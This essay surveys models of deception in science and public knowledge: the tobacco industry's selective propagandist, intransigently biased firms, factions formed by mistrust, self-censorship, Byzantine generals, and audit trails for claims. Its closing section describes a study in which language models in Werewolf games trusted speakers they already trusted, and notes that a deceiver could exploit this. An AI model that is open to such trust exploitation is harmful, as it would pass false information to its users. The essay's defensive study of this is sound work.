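Extra suspicion can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a reasoner better at telling true claims from false ones, because it prevents some serious mistakes. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how common false claims are and on the stakes.

Suppose a person believes 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and a warning lowers these rates to 80% and 25%. The change is almost entirely added suspicion, and the person gets no better at telling true claims from false ones. As before, acting on a true claim gains £100 and acting on a false one loses £900. The table shows the effect of the warning over 1,000 claims.

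| Share of claims that are false | Saved by rejecting more false claims | Lost by rejecting more true claims | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £2,700 | £9,800 | −£7,100 |
| 5% | £6,750 | £9,500 | −£2,750 |
| 10% | £13,500 | £9,000 | +£4,500 |

The warning does more harm than good if fewer than about 7% of claims are false, even though a false claim costs the person nine times what a true one gains them. That threshold would be 40% if the gain and loss were equal, and 86% if the person stood to gain £900 from a true claim and lose £100 on a false one.

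Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that disbelieving the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. In their example, rejecting sound evidence for Covid-19 vaccines is more harmful than believing that 5G phone masts cause the disease, because rejecting the evidence leads people to refuse vaccination.

Many people may already be too suspicious of news. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled experiments with 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants could tell true news from false quite well, but they were better at recognising false stories as false than true ones as true. Psychologists find the opposite tendency, called truth bias, when people judge whether a speaker is lying. A warning that helps someone deal with a persuasive seller could therefore make them worse at judging news.

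A listener can save much of the time and money spent on checking by doubting only the claims that would do real harm if false. A car buyer who believes the seller about the radio risks little, and can instead have a mechanic inspect the gearbox.

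## What happens when deceivers join a community of inquirers?

A person who can't check a claim alone can rely on a community whose members check each other's work, as medical researchers do. A deceiver may try to mislead the community or distort what the public hears from it. Philosophers of science study how such deception could work by simulating people who run tests, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

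### Testing two treatments

Most of these simulations build on a model that the economists Bala and Goyal published in 1998 and the philosopher Kevin Zollman later applied to science. In the model, doctors choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is new, and the doctors don't know whether it works slightly more often or slightly less, say 55% or 45% of the time. In fact it works 55% of the time.

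Each doctor starts with a random opinion about B. In each round, the doctors give their patients whichever treatment they think is better and share the results with the colleagues they are connected to. Only doctors who use B produce new evidence about it, so after a run of bad luck the whole group can settle on A and never discover its mistake. Zollman found that honest groups with fewer connections per member take longer but are more likely to get the right answer, because a run of misleading results doesn't reach everyone and somebody keeps testing B.

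### A propagandist who never lies

In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) used the model to study how tobacco companies kept the public in doubt about smoking. In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* told its huge readership about the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and researchers soon showed that cigarette tar produced tumours on mice. A year after the article, the heads of six American tobacco companies met and decided to use science to counter the evidence. In 1954 their new research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies, although the companies' own research had already linked smoking to health risks.

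The tobacco industry publicised independent studies that suited it, and also paid for research and published only the results it liked. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call this the Tobacco Strategy. Some of the research the industry supported was sound. Wilhelm Hueper, for example, showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, which helped tobacco companies point to causes other than smoking.

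In the simulation, policymakers run no tests of their own. They start out doubtful about B and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every study, all of them genuine, and passes the ones that happen to favour A on to all the policymakers. Under a wide range of conditions, the scientists become nearly certain that B is better while the policymakers become nearly certain that it is worse.

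Suppose, for example, that 20 scientists each give B to ten patients per round. A success favours B by a likelihood ratio of 55/45, and a failure counts equally against it, so only the balance of successes minus failures matters. An average study has a balance of +1, but about 26% of studies have more failures than successes, and their average balance is −3. The propagandist therefore has about five such studies to pass on each round, with a total balance of about −16. A policymaker who hears from ten scientists gets an average of +10 from them and about −16 from the propagandist, and so drifts towards the wrong answer.

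This policymaker would drift towards the right one only after hearing from at least 16 of the 20 scientists. One reason is that the policymaker receives some studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. A policymaker who noticed the repeats would need to hear from only nine. Weatherall and colleagues likewise found that removing this double counting weakened the propagandist but left the general pattern much the same.

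Having more scientists doesn't necessarily help. If only ten scientists were studying B, a policymaker who heard from all ten would get +10 from them and only −8 from the propagandist. With 20 scientists, the propagandist has twice as many misleading studies, but the policymaker may still have time to hear from only ten scientists.

Larger studies help a great deal, because they favor the worse treatment less often. If the 20 scientists each treated 100 patients, a policymaker would need to hear from only two of them. A bigger difference between the treatments helps in the same way. The propagandist does best when both the difference and the studies are small, which is common in medicine.

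A propagandist who pays for new studies also does better with small ones. The table shows the average result when the propagandist can afford to treat 1,000 patients with B and publishes only the studies that favour A.

| Patients in each study | Studies run | Studies that favour A | Failures minus successes in those studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 450 | 450 |
| 10 | 100 | 26 | 79 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 8 |
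| 1,000 | 1 | Almost none | Almost none |

Real journals wouldn't publish 450 studies of one patient each, so a propagandist would choose the smallest study size that still looked respectable. Weatherall and colleagues think that passing on other people's studies is often a better strategy than funding new ones, since it costs less and nobody can dismiss the results as industry-funded. They advise funders to pay for a few large studies. Scientists could also combine small studies before publishing, so that nobody can pick out the misleading ones.

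A well-meaning journalist can have a similar effect. From 1949 to 1987, US broadcasters had to cover controversial topics in a balanced way. Weatherall and colleagues simulated a journalist who reports one study for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but never faster than when the journalist picked two studies at random, and often much more slowly. With ten-patient studies, the average study favouring B has a balance of about +3.5 and the average one favouring A about −3, so reporting one of each adds only about +0.5. Two random studies would add +2 on average.

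These simulations show that the Tobacco Strategy could have worked without persuading a single scientist. They can't show that it was what delayed action on smoking, because smoking's popularity, including among doctors and legislators, and the industry's large political contributions may also have played a part. The simulated policymakers were easy to mislead because they took each study at face value and didn't consider that the results they saw had been selected. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could allow for this selection, but leave the question of how well that would protect them to later work.

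### A company that never changes its mind

Holman and Bruner, in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, consider deceivers within the scientific community. Their example is DES, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. By 1954, four randomised trials with more than 2,000 women had found no benefit, and the largest found that DES made miscarriage more likely. American doctors still wrote about 100,000 prescriptions a year for it in the 1960s. Holman and Bruner think the best explanation is marketing by the manufacturers, who kept praising the drug whatever doctors told their sales representatives.

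In their simulation, a company tests only its own drug, which is slightly worse than the alternative, and reports results that are, on average, a fixed amount better than the real ones. The company never changes its position, whatever the evidence. If every doctor uses the better drug, all new data on the worse one comes from the company. The inflated figures eventually lead a doctor to try that drug, and the doctor's honest results help to correct the others' beliefs. But once all the doctors have gone back to the better drug, the company is again the only source of data on the worse one. The community therefore never settles permanently on the truth.

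Zollman's advice to limit connections is wrong for this community. Six doctors who each had only a few connections used the better drug 42% of the time, compared with 63% when they were all connected to each other. When a member is biased, a doctor's honest results are more useful the more people they reach.

Holman and Bruner then let the doctors choose whom to trust. Each doctor used a standard statistical test to compare a source's results with their own beliefs, and gave less weight to sources whose results were too surprising. In one case, doctors with fixed connections almost never ended up prescribing the better drug, while doctors who could adjust their trust prescribed it 80% of the time. Larger biases were easier to detect, so the company had to exaggerate less to be believed.

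The rule didn't protect everyone. Some doctors kept trusting the company because it had already shaped their opinions, so its figures didn't surprise them.

### Honest people who distrust each other

The doctors' rule worked because the source whose results clashed with their beliefs was usually the dishonest one. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) studied what happens when everyone is honest but distrusts those who disagree with them.

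People in this simulation investigate two unrelated questions, such as whether vaccines are safe and whether genetically modified crops are. They share all their evidence, but each person decides how likely it is that someone else's reported result is real:

1 − *d* × *m* × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is how likely the listener thought the result was before hearing the report, *d* is how far apart the two people's opinions are, and *m* is how strongly people mistrust those who differ from them. If two people agree completely, *d* is zero and the listener is certain that the result is real. When *d* × *m* reaches 1, the formula gives *p*, so the report changes nothing. Beyond that point, people ignore the report in one version of the simulation and count it as evidence for the opposite in another.

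Disagreement about one question can therefore stop people from learning about the other. Suppose *m* is 1.5, so people stop listening at a distance of 0.67. One person thinks the crops are 75% likely to be safe, and another thinks 25%. If they agree about vaccines, the distance between them is 0.5 and they still learn from each other. If they also differ by 0.5 on vaccines, the distance is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, and they stop listening on both questions.

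When mistrust was weak, groups usually agreed on the truth. As it grew, they split into lasting camps, and a person's opinion on one of the two questions helped predict their opinion on the other. This link was strongest at intermediate levels of mistrust, because very strong mistrust split people into four camps, one for each combination of opinions. The two questions were unrelated, and the opinions that went together varied from one run to the next. Weatherall and O'Connor don't deny that ideology also creates political factions, but their result shows that factions can form without a shared ideology.

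Stronger mistrust also left fewer people with true beliefs. People who wrongly prefer the worse option stop testing the better one, so they depend on others for evidence about it. But that evidence comes from people they no longer trust.

Distrust guided by disagreement can thus have the same effect as a deceiver, leaving part of the community with a false belief that the available evidence would correct, as happened to the propagandist's policymakers. A real deceiver could also exploit the rule by professing all of a group's opinions. The deceiver would then be at a distance of zero, so the group would treat their evidence as certain while ignoring an honest outsider.

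Weatherall and O'Connor warn against concluding that people should trust everybody. Mistrust can only do harm in their simulation because all the evidence is genuine, but it can help when some members are spreading falsehoods. Deciding whom to mistrust is difficult. Pozzi, in *From Individual Trust to Collective Knowledge*, models people who instead adjust their trust according to how accurate a source has been. Past accuracy is a better guide only if people learn the right answers from somewhere other than their own opinions. Otherwise, a source that disagrees with them will look inaccurate.

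### Leaving things out to avoid punishment

Members of a community may also filter evidence because they fear each other. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis imagines a society divided into Blues and Greens. A third of all facts seem to support the Blues, a third seem to support the Greens, and the rest help neither. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one blue fact for every three green ones is suspected of being a Blue. They may lose friends or miss promotions, even though no law forbids what they said.

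Suppose nine facts bear on a decision, three in each of three colours. Davis measures the quality of the decision by the entropy of the discussion, which is highest, at log₂ 9 or 3.17, when all nine facts get equal attention. Green partisans report only the green and grey facts, which lowers the quality to log₂ 6, or 2.58.

Honest people who want to avoid punishment can each report all the green and grey facts but only one blue one. If they choose different blue facts, all three come out, but each gets a third as much attention as the others. Each green or grey fact then gets 1/7 of the attention and each blue fact 1/21, so the quality is

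6 × 1/7 × log₂ 7 + 3 × 1/21 × log₂ 21 ≈ 3.03

Davis asks readers to be sceptical of these "made-up modeling assumptions". He chose nine equally relevant facts and the entropy measure to make the arithmetic easy, and says a more realistic model might include many more facts of decreasing relevance. He adds that if he had unconsciously chosen the assumptions to get the conclusion he reached, he would be doing what he was criticising.

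The score of 3.03 looks close to the maximum, but it depends on people choosing different blue facts. If they all picked the same one, perhaps because it was the safest, the score would fall to log₂ 7, or 2.81. An even spread of attention also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A newcomer who counted how often people mentioned each side's facts would hear three green mentions for every blue one, and could conclude that the evidence strongly favoured the Greens.

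This kind of filtering is harder to notice than a lone deceiver's. Davis points out that if one person reports selectively, their reports will differ from everyone else's. But when the whole community is under the same pressure, comparing its members' reports won't reveal what is missing.

### Reasoning when anyone might be lying

Deferring to whatever a community treats as settled gives people a common basis for acting together and protects them from cranks. The blogger Jessica Taylor once found this approach appealing but came to think that it fails when deception is common. The settled view leaves out what only a few people know, and may include lies. If you saw Bob steal your wallet, you should watch your belongings around him even if you can't convince anyone else.

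Taylor compares the situation to the fog of war, in which soldiers have to act on what they can see before headquarters has the full picture. Each member of a community likewise has to judge their sources from what they know about them, rather than leave this to the group. Taylor still wants people to pool what they know when possible. But a commenter warned that the more people defer to a shared view, the more a deceiver gains by changing it.

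Another commenter doubted that people could question the shared view very far, since they rely on it even to know that Syria exists. Someone replied by suggesting that people hold such beliefs provisionally, recheck a few at random, and pay attention when somebody points out that an important one may be wrong.

The same person asked whether a group could find a method that works for those who use it, whatever everyone else does. They thought the group could probably reach good conclusions even if 99% of participants were adversaries, including some who acted in good faith until they could gain by stopping. They thought this was easiest when a bad decision quickly provides some evidence about who can't be trusted.

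A simple case shows how so few honest people could be enough. Suppose you have 100 advisers, only one of whom is always honest and right, and you face a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each time, you follow the majority of the remaining advisers, learn the right answer, and drop everyone who was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of those left, so after at most six mistakes only the honest adviser remains.

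This works only if the right answer becomes known. The advisers could also tell the truth about small matters and lie only when a decision could ruin you. Other commenters doubted that groups could do as well on subjects where only a few people can see the facts, or where members fear that sharing what they know will help their enemies.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves a much stricter limit for a related problem in computer science. Generals around an enemy city have to agree on a plan by sending messengers, but some of the generals may be traitors. The loyal generals must all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors must not be able to make them adopt a bad one. With unsigned messages, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal.

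Three generals, a commander and two lieutenants, can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells one lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant says the order was to retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the lieutenant who heard "attack" can't tell which. With a third lieutenant and still only one traitor, the lieutenants could compare what they had heard and follow the majority. If messages are signed and nobody can forge them, the generals can cope with any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can't misreport a signed order.

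This limit of one-third can't be used to work out how many liars a scientific community can tolerate, because it applies to reaching agreement and scientists need to be right. If a loyal commander is mistaken about the enemy's strength, a successful method will lead all the loyal generals to repeat the mistake. The method with 100 advisers also relies on a later result to reveal who was lying, and the generals have none. Scientists can run their own tests, and one who finds the truth doesn't need everyone else to accept it.

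The generals' task is easier in other ways, because they know how many generals there are and who sent each message, while on the internet one deceiver may run hundreds of accounts. Unforgeable signatures would also help scientists less. A signature proves who wrote something but not that it is true or complete, so the propagandist could still have misled people by passing on only genuinely signed studies.

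### Auditing the chain behind a claim

Most public claims depend on a chain of other people's statements, inferences and certificates. In *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models*, Moldoveanu and Baum (2026) propose a framework for studying how deceivers exploit such chains. They argue that deceivers take advantage of the same commitments that normally make a claim trustworthy, and that the usual talk of echo chambers and spreading misinformation misses this important part of the problem. For example, a company might truthfully say that its laboratory is accredited, even though the accreditation doesn't cover the test in question.

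In an earlier paper, *Knowledge, Trust, Security and Covertness In Massively Distributed Social Platforms* (2021), Moldoveanu and Baum divide the trust that such a deceiver abuses into two parts. Trusting someone's integrity means knowing that they would assert a relevant claim if, and only if, they knew it was true. Trusting their competence means knowing that if the claim were true, they would know it. Someone who trusts a source in both ways will also draw conclusions from its silence, such as that a danger it hasn't mentioned doesn't exist, so a deceiver can mislead them by saying nothing.

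The 2026 framework includes auditing the inferences behind a public claim and repairing the damage when someone has broken trust by making those inferences impossible to check. It uses a network to represent who knows what and who knows what others know. It also treats an assertion as committing the speaker to further claims, so an auditor can ask whether the speaker was entitled to make it.

*Symposium* (2026) describes such a system for communities of AI agents that do scientific research. An agent has to link each assertion to the evidence or earlier assertions it depends on. Readers can follow the links and see when arguments that look independent rest on the same source.

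Such records could be useful because language models may trust the wrong speakers. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) tested 40 models on Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the others, and found that models uncritically believed speakers they already trusted. A deceiver could win a model's trust and then feed it false information. Requiring the model to trace each claim to its evidence would give it some protection.

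Tracing a claim to its evidence is less effective against someone who deceives by selecting true evidence. An auditor who checked every study the propagandist passed on would find each one genuine and accurately reported by the scientists. To detect the deception, the auditor would also need a list of every study run on the question, including those whose results nobody had passed on.
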